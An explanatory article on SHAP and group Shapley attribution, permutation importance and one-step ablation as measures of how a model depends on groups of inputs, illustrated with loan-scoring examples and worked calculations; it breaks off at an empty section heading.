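# SHAP attribution, permutation importance and one-step ablation as measures of a model's dependence on groups of inputs

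## What it means for a model to depend on a group of inputs

A trained machine-learning model depends on a group of inputs to the extent that its output or accuracy changes when the information in that group is no longer available. People measure this dependence to explain individual decisions and to decide which data sources are worth paying for or protecting. Three measures are common. SHAP attribution (short for "Shapley additive explanations") divides one prediction among its inputs. Permutation importance is the amount by which average performance falls when an analyst shuffles a group's values across cases. One-step ablation is the immediate change in the output when an analyst removes one group from one case. The three are easy to confuse because they all measure the effect of removing information.

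### Score, decision, margin and loss

A loan model is a convenient example because its inputs come from several sources. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) describe those available to a retail lender in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, using data from the Danish lender Nykredit. At application, the borrower submits income statements, tax information, an overview of assets and debts, a household budget and the purpose of the loan. The lender adds records from credit registries and credit bureaus, which collect people's borrowing histories. Once the loan is running, the lender also has account transactions, which lenders usually condense into variables such as savings, available funds and the share of a credit limit in use.

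Each column of numbers from these sources is an input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model is a function that takes a row of inputs and returns a number, called the score. Suppose the score is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender compares it with a threshold to reach a discrete decision, for instance approving everyone who scores 0.80 or above.

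*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) distinguishes predicting that someone will default from refusing them credit. A lender may combine the predicted probability with costs and benefits, and may lend to a fairly risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough. The threshold for refusing credit is therefore a business choice, which the lender can change without changing the model.

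The margin is the distance between the score and the point at which the decision would change. If a lender's approval threshold is 0.80, an applicant who scores 0.93 is approved with a margin of 0.13, and one who scores 0.81 is approved with a margin of 0.01. If a fault in the data lowers both scores by 0.05, only the second applicant is denied. Where a model chooses among several classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest-scoring classes. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) measures that gap on a logarithmic scale to compare neural networks with tree-based models.

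Loss measures error, so computing it requires the true outcome. A common choice is squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) and f(x) is the score. If an applicant with a score of 0.93 repays, the loss is 0.0049; if the same applicant defaults, it is 0.8649. The average loss over many cases summarizes how well the model performs, and lower is better. An analyst can compute a score and a margin for someone who applied this morning, but can compute the loss only once the loan's outcome is known. In the Nykredit data, the default label covers the twelve months after each observation.

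### Why the questions concern groups

An input group is any set of inputs that the analyst treats as one unit. A loan model may have hundreds of columns, and a single field, such as the purpose of the loan, typically becomes a set of yes/no columns, one for each possible purpose. Removing one of those columns while keeping the others simulates an event that will hardly ever occur. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) lists such columns and time-lagged inputs as cases where interpreting columns individually can mislead. It also mentions sensor data, where the natural unit is everything that one sensor records.

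Inputs in a group can also fail together. Brunholm and colleagues note that application data goes stale all at once, because the borrower reports it once and the lender rarely repeats the manual work of collecting it. If the borrower then loses a job, the income statement and the household budget go out of date at the same moment, while the transaction data keeps updating. Failures can also start in the pipeline, the chain of programs that prepares the inputs in a deployed system. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes "silent" bugs that leave some subset of the inputs corrupted or stale. The model still returns scores, and because true outcomes arrive late, the people running it may have no direct way to see that accuracy has dropped.

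The credit bureau Equifax had a fault of this kind in 2022. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), a code change on 17 March made certain scoring models calculate date-based attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. One such attribute was whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The error lasted until 8 April. Over 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

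Equifax (2022) had earlier reported that fewer than 300,000 consumers' scores shifted by 25 points or more, and added that a shifted score need not mean a worse credit decision. That argument is right, although the company had an obvious interest in making it. Whether a 25-point drop turned an approval into a denial depended on how far above the lender's threshold the consumer started. That may be why the CFPB described the harm much less precisely than it counted the scores, saying that "thousands" of consumers may have received less favourable terms.

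### Three questions about the same model

Suppose the loan model has approved an applicant, and a credit officer who has to explain the approval wants to know how much each group contributed to the score. Attribution methods give one number per group, and the numbers add up to the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score, such as that of an average applicant. Shapley-based methods compute each number by averaging the group's contribution over all the orders in which the groups could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that the numbers have meaning only relative to what the analyst compared the case with and what it means for an input to be absent. Changing either choice can change the attribution for the same model and applicant.

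The bank's head of risk instead wants to know how much the model's performance across all applicants relies on, say, bureau data. To compute permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the bureau records among past applicants, so that each one gets somebody else's complete record, and measures how much the average loss rises. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls this "model reliance" and expresses it as the ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before. A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it leaves the loss unchanged. Au and colleagues use the difference between the two losses, which keeps the result in the units of the loss.

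An engineer on duty when the bureau feed goes down needs to know what happens to this applicant if the bureau data is missing. One-step ablation tests this directly by replacing the bureau data with fixed baseline values, leaving everything else alone, running the same model again and recording the change. It takes one extra run of the model per group. Cenacchi and colleagues record the change as a drop in the margin, which at least keeps the result on the scale used to make the decision.

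*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, in which three choices define a method: how it removes information, which aspect of the model's behaviour it tracks, and how it condenses the results into one number per input. SHAP tracks a single prediction and condenses the results with the Shapley average. A permutation test tracks the loss over a whole dataset and scores each input by the effect of removing it alone from the full set. Occlusion, the closest of these methods to one-step ablation, blanks out part of an input and reruns the model. It tracks a single prediction, as SHAP does, but scores each part by the effect of removing it alone, as the permutation test does. Two of the measures can therefore disagree about a group even when both are computed correctly.

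People often use all three measures to try to find out which groups of inputs would have to fail before the model's decision changed. This matters to anyone who has to keep a system running. None of the measures is defined as an answer to that question, and whether their results can be used to answer it is a separate matter.

### One case or all cases

Covert and colleagues make the usual distinction between local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which explain a model's behaviour across the dataset. SHAP attribution and one-step ablation are local methods, while permutation importance is global.

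Global and local dependence can differ greatly. Suppose bureau data matters only for the 2% of applicants with an old default on file. If shuffling it raises the loss by 0.40 for those applicants and by nothing for everyone else, the average loss rises by 0.008, and bureau data will rank near the bottom of the input groups. Yet the model's decision on an applicant in that 2% may depend entirely on it. An analyst can average local results to get a global one, but can't recover the local results from the average.

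Global and local methods also differ in how well their statistical properties are understood. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that the estimates of most global methods have been shown to converge as data accumulates, while the theoretical understanding of popular local methods, including local Shapley values, remains limited. This is a reason to be cautious about local numbers, but it doesn't justify using a global measure to answer a question about one applicant.

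### The fixed model and the information in the data

Suppose an applicant's income appears twice in the data, in the tax record and in the salary payments to a bank account, and the trained model takes it only from the tax record. The model then depends heavily on the tax record, and its score will change if that field fails, even though the salary payments contain the same information. If the bank had trained a new model without the tax record, that model could have learned to use the salary payments and might have performed almost as well. The tax record is therefore important to this model but adds little to the rest of the data.

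Retrained ablation means removing a group of inputs and training a new model without it. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this from model reliance because it compares two models, and so does not measure how much either one relies on the group. They add that many models may fit the same data about equally well while relying on different inputs, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

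Some texts call a feature "unavailable" without distinguishing between one missing during training and one missing when the model is in service. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a work on gamma-ray astronomy, separates which features a model relies on from how far performance would fall if a feature were unavailable, and recommends retraining to measure the latter. Retraining is sensible for a team deciding which quantities its next model should use, but it does not help the engineer with the broken bureau feed, because the model in service that night learned to use bureau data.

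Studies that compare data sources in lending often retrain the model on each set of inputs. *AI-BAAM* (2025) does this for credit scoring of small Malaysian businesses, using logistic regression. It reports the distance between the score distributions of good and bad accounts as 24.11 with application data alone, 74.48 with bank statements alone and 96.84 with both. This is decent evidence that bank statements carry more information about repayment than application forms do, at least for that kind of model. It doesn't show how the combined model would treat an applicant whose bank statements failed to load.

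The result of retraining a model with or without a group of inputs depends on the training method as well as on the information in the group. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) tested combinations of transaction sources for predicting credit default and found that adding a source sometimes made performance worse. The models could take in only a limited amount of history, so less useful transactions took the place of more useful ones.

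Attribution methods divide in the same way. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received a contribution of zero from Shapley values that track only what the model does with its inputs, but a nonzero one from Shapley values that also account for correlations in the data, because it is correlated with inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues prefer the first version for a bank explaining a loan denial, and the second for biologists searching for the genes behind a response to a drug. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and predictions without access to the model, so it can only be true to the data. If the concern is what a deployed system will do when a source fails,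 dependence should be measured on the fixed model.

Even a perfect account of the fixed model describes only the model. For example, blanking out an applicant's income shows how the model responds to a missing field, but not how losing that income would affect the applicant's chance of repaying.

### A running example

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a small invented model that is simple enough to work through by hand. In an adapted form it has three input groups, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or removed (0). It may help to think of A as the applicant's own documents, B as account transactions and C as the bureau record. The score is

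score = (A + B)(1 + 10C)

and the decision is positive, meaning that the lender approves, when the score is at least 1. The score is in arbitrary points, not a probability. With all three groups present it is (1 + 1)(1 + 10) = 22, so the decision is positive and the margin is 22 − 1 = 21. These are the scores for every possible combination:

| Groups present | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
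| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

For this one applicant, the eight rows fully describe how the model responds to losing whole groups. Such a complete list is rarely practical for real models, because the number of combinations doubles with each added group and passes a million at twenty groups. The table is enough to calculate a SHAP attribution and a one-step ablation. Permutation importance can't be calculated from one applicant, because it requires a set of cases to shuffle inputs across and the true outcome of each case.

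## Choosing the groups, the output and the removal rule

In the running example the groups are given, the score is the only output, and removing a group means setting it to 0. With a real model the analyst has to choose the groups, the output and the removal rule before computing anything, and each choice can change which groups look important.

### Grouping the inputs

The most mechanical option is one group per original field. Cenacchi and colleagues do this by tracing each column the model receives back to its raw variable. Another analyst can reproduce the grouping from the preprocessing code, and a whole field can plausibly go missing. Keeping a field's columns together also prevents impossible applicants, such as one with two loan purposes. In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) therefore switched a whole field at once to another valid category, which made their results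 less noisy.

Fields are often too fine a unit for questions about failure, because a broken feed takes out all of its fields at once. Grouping fields by data source or workflow step accounts for this. Cenacchi and colleagues recommend using such groups instead of their own default where an organization can define them. But defining them requires knowledge of the pipeline, and two people who know it may choose different groups.

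Grouping inputs by type can mislead when each group is meant to hold inputs that fail together. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, suggest sorting the inputs of a house-price model into house attributes, luxury amenities, locality, surroundings and sales history. A buyer would understand an explanation based on these groups. But the distances to the nearest gym and to public transport may come from different databases, in which case they won't fail together.

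A third option is to have an algorithm cluster statistically dependent inputs. Jullum and colleagues point out that a Shapley attribution spreads the joint contribution of such inputs over many small values, so it goes unnoticed. Au and colleagues add that many explanation methods assume independent inputs, which can be roughly true between well-chosen groups even where it is false within them. However, the clusters may cut across data sources, and the result for one cluster is then of little use for judging the effect of any particular outage.

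However the analyst groups the inputs, using fewer groups greatly reduces computation. Going from 50 inputs to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in each Shapley sum by a factor of more than 10¹³. Jullum and colleagues see no single best grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction under several.

Putting interchangeable inputs in separate groups can hide the model's reliance on them. Suppose a model gives an applicant 0.93 if either the tax record or the salary payments show a good income, and 0.70 if neither does. The approval threshold is 0.80. Removing either input alone leaves the score at 0.93, so as separate groups they each get an ablation result of zero, which makes income seem not to matter. Removing both as one group lowers the score by 0.23, enough to turn the approval into a denial. A Shapley attribution would give each input 0.115, which is better than zero but still smaller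 than the 0.13 margin between the score and the threshold. Cenacchi and colleagues list redundant groups among the conditions under which their method understates fragility.

Something similar happens in production systems. *FORTE* (2026) describes a framework for pruning inputs from an industrial recommender system whose model receives several features through more than one slot. One group of embeddings (learned numerical codes) had an estimate of +0.080% in one slot and −0.050% in another. The data determined the groups' total well, but not how to divide it among them.

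For questions about failure, it is sensible to group inputs by source, check for strong dependence between the groups, and also test the union of any two groups that could substitute for each other. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give similar advice for single inputs. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of inputs together and then retrain the model, because the separate importances of two inputs do not determine their joint importance.

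### Choosing the output

Many classifiers compute log-odds first and convert them to a probability p at the end. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and larger values correspond to higher probabilities. The conversion is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. This flattening, called saturation, distorts measures of dependence.

Suppose two groups each contribute 3 to an applicant's log-odds of 6. Removing the first lowers the log-odds from 6 to 3 and the probability by 0.045, from 0.998 to 0.953. Removing the second as well lowers the log-odds from 3 to 0 and the probability by 0.453, from 0.953 to 0.500. The groups contribute equally to the log-odds, but the second looks ten times as important on the probability scale only because it was removed second.

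The distortion is worst for confident predictions, which people are least inclined to worry about. A threshold of 0.80 corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39. In the example, the first removal uses up 65% of the margin in log-odds but only 23% in probability. Someone looking at the probability would conclude that the approval was still safe, but removing another group with the same effect on the log-odds would reverse it.

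Log-odds, however, magnify differences of little practical importance. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.30, slightly more than a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 does. Some models, such as random forests, can also return a probability of exactly 1, for which the log-odds are infinite. Cenacchi and colleagues clip the probabilities before converting them, so the margin for the most confident cases depends partly on where they clip. Probability is the better choice when the lender uses the number itself, for example to set an interest rate.

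People usually care most about the decision, but it is too coarse an output for ranking groups. In the running example, removing any one group leaves the approval in place, so all three groups would score zero.

Removing a group can lower the loss. If the applicant with log-odds of 6 later defaults, removing the first group lowers the squared error from 0.995 to 0.907. The group increased the loss even though it raised the margin in favor of approval. Loss is therefore suitable for deciding whether a data source improves the model, but not for finding which groups a particular decision depends on.

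A model with several outputs needs a separate analysis for each. *FORTE* reports estimates in terms of AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. For one group of inputs, the estimate was −0.042% on a prediction task where the model relied on the group, and +8.385% on another task where the engineers could remove it.

The margin in log-odds, recorded together with the decision, is usually the best output for finding which groups must fail before the decision changes.

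### Four ways to remove a group

Most models need a value in every column, so removing a group means putting something else in its place. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write three common removal rules as one formula:

score without the group = average of f(x, z) over the replacement values z

Here x stands for the inputs that remain and z for the values that fill the removed columns. The rules differ in where z comes from. Retraining is a fourth option and needs no replacement values.

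An example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the results of different removal rules can differ. As before, income appears in both the tax record and the salary payments, and the model takes it only from the tax record. Suppose the two sources always agree, income is either high (1) or low (0), half of all applicants are in each category, and the score equals the income figure. An applicant with a high income therefore scores 1.

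| Removal rule | Score without tax record | Score without salary payments | Score without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draws from all applicants | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Draws conditional on the remaining inputs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retraining on the remaining inputs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a **fixed baseline**, the analyst overwrites the group's columns with preset values, as in one-step ablation. These values are hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros can give odd results, because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If the baseline is the training mean, height gets zero attribution for a person of exactly average height, however heavily the model uses it. The mean of a yes/no column is also an impossible value such as 0.3, so Hameed and colleagues use the most common category instead.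 For questions about outages, the values that the production system inserts when the feed is down are a better baseline than any of these.

To replace a group with **draws from its overall distribution**, the analyst picks a past applicant at random, copies that person's entire bureau record into the current case and runs the model, then repeats this many times and averages the scores. Copying the entire record preserves the relationships within it. The result can differ from that of a mean baseline because a nonlinear model's average output is generally not its output for average inputs. Permutation importance uses the same kind of draw.

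**Draws conditional on the remaining inputs.** The procedure is the same, except that the replacement record has to come from someone who resembles the current applicant on all the remaining inputs. In the example, every applicant with high salary payments also has a high income in the tax record, so the score stays at 1. Real data seldom contain enough matches. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that when every value in a case is unique, the case matches only itself. The first input in each order then gets all the credit, so after averaging over the orders, every input gets the same attribution regardless of what the model does. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

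The alternative is to estimate the conditional distribution with a second model. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) develops several ways to do this, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables. Errors in the second model cause errors in the explanation of the first.

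*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* says an advantage of retraining is that the new model never has to process artificial inputs. It considers one training run per input manageable for about ten inputs. A Shapley attribution with retraining would need a model for every combination of groups, or 1,024 models for ten groups.

In the table, the tax record looks dispensable under both conditional draws and retraining. Only the last column, where the two sources form one group, shows that income matters under all four rules.

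### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which kind of draw a Shapley attribution should use. The dispute goes back to SHAP's inventors, who defined a missing input by conditional draws but found these hard to compute, so they used draws from the overall distribution as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that draws from the overall distribution should have been the definition.

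Their argument treats the model's inputs as causes of its output. To learn what one input does, an experimenter sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs distributed as they were. With conditional draws, setting the salary payments high makes the tax record high too, and the tax record raises the score. It is sound to infer that an applicant with high salary payments also has a high tax record, but crediting the salary payments with that rise in the score misdescribes how the model computes it.

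In the table above, the average score is 0.5 when neither source is known. Under conditional draws, adding the salary payments first raises it to 1, and adding them second changes nothing, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The tax record also gets 0.25, so the salary payments receive half the credit even though the model never uses them. With draws from all applicants, the salary payments get 0 and the tax record gets 0.5.

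Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional draws on similar grounds. They hold that an input the model ignores should get zero attribution (the Dummy axiom). Their linear model, trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available inputs, but conditional draws gave the other seven non-zero attributions. In a fairness audit, a result like that could wrongly convince people that a model uses a protected characteristic.

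Aas and colleagues disagree. They warn that treating inputs as independent, which they rarely are in practice, can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the position, draws that ignore dependence evaluate the model at points where real data never lie, and this can inflate the attributions of highly correlated inputs. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, repeats the warning.

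The simulations by Aas and colleagues show convincingly that draws from the overall distribution approximate the conditional Shapley values badly when inputs are dependent. But the simulations can't settle which removal rule to use, because they measure accuracy by closeness to those values. Janzing and colleagues could accept the result and still reject the conditional values as a target.

Chen and colleagues tested the two positions, "true to the model" and "true to the data", each in a setting that suits it. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs, up to ten, to the mean one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the model-true attributions. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's model-true attribution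 is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the output falls when that input is set to the mean.

In their more informative gene experiment, they simulated a drug response driven by 40 out of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated set and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by data-true attributions recovered more of the 40. Giving credit to unused inputs helped because some of them were real causes that the model had left out. Chen and colleagues also suggest that in fairness audits, credit for an excluded characteristic may reveal that the model depends on it through a proxy.

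The argument for staying true to the model is stronger when the goal is to predict what a deployed model will do if a source fails. The exception is a production system that fills a missing field with an estimate based on the fields that arrived. Conditional draws resemble those estimates, but a simulation of outages should use the system's own estimates.

The terminology varies. Draws from the overall distribution appear as "marginal", "interventional" or "unconditional", and conditional draws also appear as "observational".

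### Impossible cases

The complaint about unrealistic points applies to permutation importance as much as to SHAP. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy across patients makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates.

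Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on simulated data, where the correct order of the inputs is known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In each of 50 simulations they drew 2,000 cases, trained several models and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. With independent inputs, the random forests, neural networks and linear models all recovered the correct order. When Hooker and Mentch set the correlation between inputs 1 and 2 to 0.9, the linear models still did so, but the forests and networks ranked these two inputs above inputs 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight, and frequently above the input with a weight of 1.2.

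*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with exact reference values. If the shuffling preserves the correlation, the importance of inputs 1 and 2 should drop from 0.167 to 0.033, since each adds little to the other. Under ordinary shuffling, it stayed near 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and rose for the random forest. Borgonovo and colleagues treat all three results as errors. That is too strict for someone studying a fixed model, because the true formula gives both inputs a weight of 1 whatever their correlation, and shuffling either input in that formula yields 0.167. The forest's extra importance is an error on either view.

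The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, in which the average home value is about 22.5 (in thousands of dollars). The model predicted well, with an R² of about 0.92 on test data, but shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the loss by about 220, far more than the variance of the home values (about 84). Restricting the shuffling to plausible values cut the increase to 0.72. For one home that the model valued at 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate, and one of the predictions used in the calculation was −1000.

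The neural network and the random forest were affected much less on the same data, so no type of model is safe or unsafe in general. A plain weighted sum extrapolates harmlessly when the true relationship is also a weighted sum, as in the simulation by Hooker and Mentch. When a regression includes products of inputs, an unusual combination of input values can produce almost any prediction.

Analysts sometimes have good reason to test a model on impossible cases. When the bureau feed fails and the pipeline fills its columns with zeros, the deployed model receives a combination of inputs that no applicant ever had, and the engineer needs to know about its erratic response. The objection to impossible cases applies to replacement values that would never occur in service, which usually include other people's bureau records.

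Evaluating models on impossible cases also makes deception possible. Lin and colleagues show that fixed baselines and draws from the overall distribution can give different attributions to two models that agree on all realistic inputs but differ elsewhere. They cite earlier work in which researchers modified models to hide their reliance on sensitive inputs from SHAP. Conditional draws give the two models the same attributions, at least if the analyst knows the conditional distribution exactly, but these attributions may change more sharply when the case changes slightly.

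### How much the removal rule changes the result

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) computed Shapley values for house prices under seven removal rules, including zeros, means, draws from the training data, conditional draws and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models. The average attributions of grade, floor area and a location in Bellevue varied substantially between rules.

The removal rule also affects the tests that researchers use to compare attribution methods. In a deletion test, the analyst removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods in such tests is highly sensitive to the baseline. A published ranking is therefore a poor reason to prefer one method unless the test's baseline suits the application.

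Switching to conditional draws does not make the rankings of correlated inputs stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for inputs with equal effects by showing that, for any model that ranks one above the other, an equally accurate model ranks them the other way round. When the effects differ, conditional SHAP can in principle tell the inputs apart. The paper's experiments found no setting in which switching helped, but they used an approximation built into the *shap* package, so they are weak evidence about exact conditional values.

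Hameed and colleagues propose two checks on a removal rule that take little compute. The first is to train a second model on randomly shuffled outcomes, so that it has no real relationship to learn. If removing inputs pushes the original model's performance below the second model's, lost information doesn't fully explain the drop, and unrealistic inputs are the likely cause. The second is to add a few columns of random noise before training. Any input that ranks below the noise is probably unimportant, and its exact rank is not meaningful.

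Analysts can also choose a removal rule without realizing it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP draw from the overall distribution by default but also offer an older method that relies on the paths through the trees. Two people who run TreeSHAP on the same model with different settings may therefore get different attributions.

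## Attributing one prediction to groups with Shapley values

Once an analyst has chosen the groups, the output and the removal rule, a simple way to explain a score is to remove every group, add the groups back one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes when added. Banks often explain changes in their loss forecasts this way. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, call this procedure a walk and point out that the changes always add up to the total, but each input's share depends on the order in which the inputs are added. In the running example, C gets 20 points if it is added last and none if it is added first.

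The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. In a group Shapley value, each input group is one player.

### The formula and its weights

For a group g, the group Shapley value is

φ(g) = sum over all T of [ |T|! × (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T and g) − v(T) ]

Here G is the number of groups. T runs over every set of groups that leaves out g, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of groups in T. v(T) is the score when the groups in T are present and the removal rule has replaced the rest, so the second bracket is the change in the score from adding g to T.

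The first bracket is a weight. It equals the share of all orders in which exactly the groups in T come before g. There are |T|! ways to arrange the groups before g, (G − |T| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and G! orders in total. With three groups, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one group and 1/3 for the set of two. For C in the running example, this gives

φ(C) = 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (11 − 1) + 1/6 × (11 − 1) + 1/3 × (22 − 2) = 10

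Going through all six orders, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues do, leads to the same result:

| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Multiplying out the score gives A + B + 10AC + 10BC, so A and B each add 1 point alone and another 10 when combined with C. The Shapley value splits each 10-point interaction equally between the two groups involved. A and B therefore get 1 + 5 = 6 each, while C gets 5 + 5 = 10, the largest value, even though it scores nothing alone.

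### The properties that single it out

The most useful property of Shapley values is efficiency, which means they add up exactly to the prediction minus the reference value (the score with every group removed). In the example, 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 − 0. If the sum differs, the calculation contains a mistake or an approximation.

Shapley values have three other properties. By symmetry, two groups that add the same amount to every combination of the other groups get equal values, as A and B do. By the dummy property, a group that never changes the score gets zero. By linearity, if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each group's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two models, so software can compute attributions for a forest of decision trees one tree at a time. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) states that, for groups, no other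 way of dividing the total has all four properties.

Shapley values are unique only for a given choice of players, here the groups, so their uniqueness is a limited reason to prefer them. Splitting one group into two creates a different game and can change the values even of groups that the analyst left alone.

### Why adding up single inputs gives a different answer

Many analysts compute SHAP values for single inputs and add them up within each group, but the sum can differ from the Shapley value of the group treated as one player. Suppose the score is the product of three inputs, x₁ × x₂ × x₃, all equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. The score is 1 only when all three are present, so in every order the last input added raises it from 0 to 1. Each input is last in a third of the orders, so its SHAP value is 1/3, and the sum for the pair {1, 2} is 2/3. If the pair is treated as one player,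 there are only two players. Each is last in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Input 3's value rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the input nor the model has changed.

Summing the values of a group's inputs can also give the group too little. In an example adapted from *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), the score is x₂ × x₃, and the model ignores x₁, an exact copy of x₂. All three inputs are 1 for this case, their averages are 0, and x₃ is independent of the other two. Under conditional draws, knowing one copy determines the other, so the expected score rises from 0 to 1 once x₃ and either copy are present. In two thirds of the orders, x₃ completes that combination, which leaves 1/6 for each copy, or 1/3 together. Treated as one group, the copies get 1/2.

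Jullum and colleagues prove that the two calculations agree if the groups are statistically independent and the score is a sum of separate functions, one per group, with no interactions across groups. Each group's value is then its own function's output for this case minus that function's average output. They need independence because they use conditional draws. With a fixed baseline or draws from the overall distribution, the removal rule doesn't account for dependence between groups, so the condition on the score is enough.

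Even that condition is stricter than necessary. With the same removal rules, the results still agree when two inputs in different groups interact only with each other, because both calculations split the interaction equally between the two groups. The results can differ only when at least three inputs interact, as in the product above.

Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations to measure how much the results differ when the conditions fail. They drew ten normally distributed inputs with correlations from 0 to 0.9, sorted them into three or five groups, and compared the two calculations on 100 cases. For linear models, the difference was close to zero without correlation and grew with it. Adding products of inputs from different groups did not alone increase the difference. The differences were larger with three groups than with five. In another experiment, they fixed the correlation within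 groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The difference stayed small when the groups were only weakly correlated with each other, so strong dependence within a group does not by itself cause a large difference.

For a model made of cosines plus terms such as a × b² that combine inputs from different groups, they found a large difference between the two calculations even when all the inputs were independent, and they explained it by the interactions. But every interaction in that model involves only two inputs, so the two calculations should have agreed exactly. Numerical error seems a more likely explanation, since they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws and cubic terms make such estimates noisy. The simulations are therefore better evidence about correlation than about interactions.

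For questions about groups, the group Shapley value is a better choice than summed SHAP. The strongest argument is in *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024), which shows that summed SHAP can depend on how a lender records its data. The paper's toy model predicts default from two counts of late payments and one other input. For one borrower, either the late payments or the other input alone would raise the predicted probability from almost 0 to almost 1. All of this borrower's late payments are more than three months late. If the lender counts payments under and over three months late separately, the first count is zero and the summed SHAP for late payments is 1/2. If the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number over three months late, both counts are high and the sum is 2/3. The information and the prediction are the same either way, and the group Shapley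 value stays at 1/2.

In another of their examples, a borrower has more late payments than before, yet the summed SHAP value for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.16, while the group value stays at about 1. They found a similar reversal in a public credit-scoring dataset, where the late-payment group's summed contribution towards default fell when one payment went from 30 to 60 days late. A lender would struggle to justify that explanation to a customer or a regulator.

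Group Shapley values still depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes this problem in payments to suppliers of training data, where a supplier can raise its total payment by splitting its data among several shell companies. An analyst could likewise make a data source look more important by listing it as several groups. Mei and Lin recommend fixing the groups before looking at any results, a precaution that takes little effort.

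### Signs and group size

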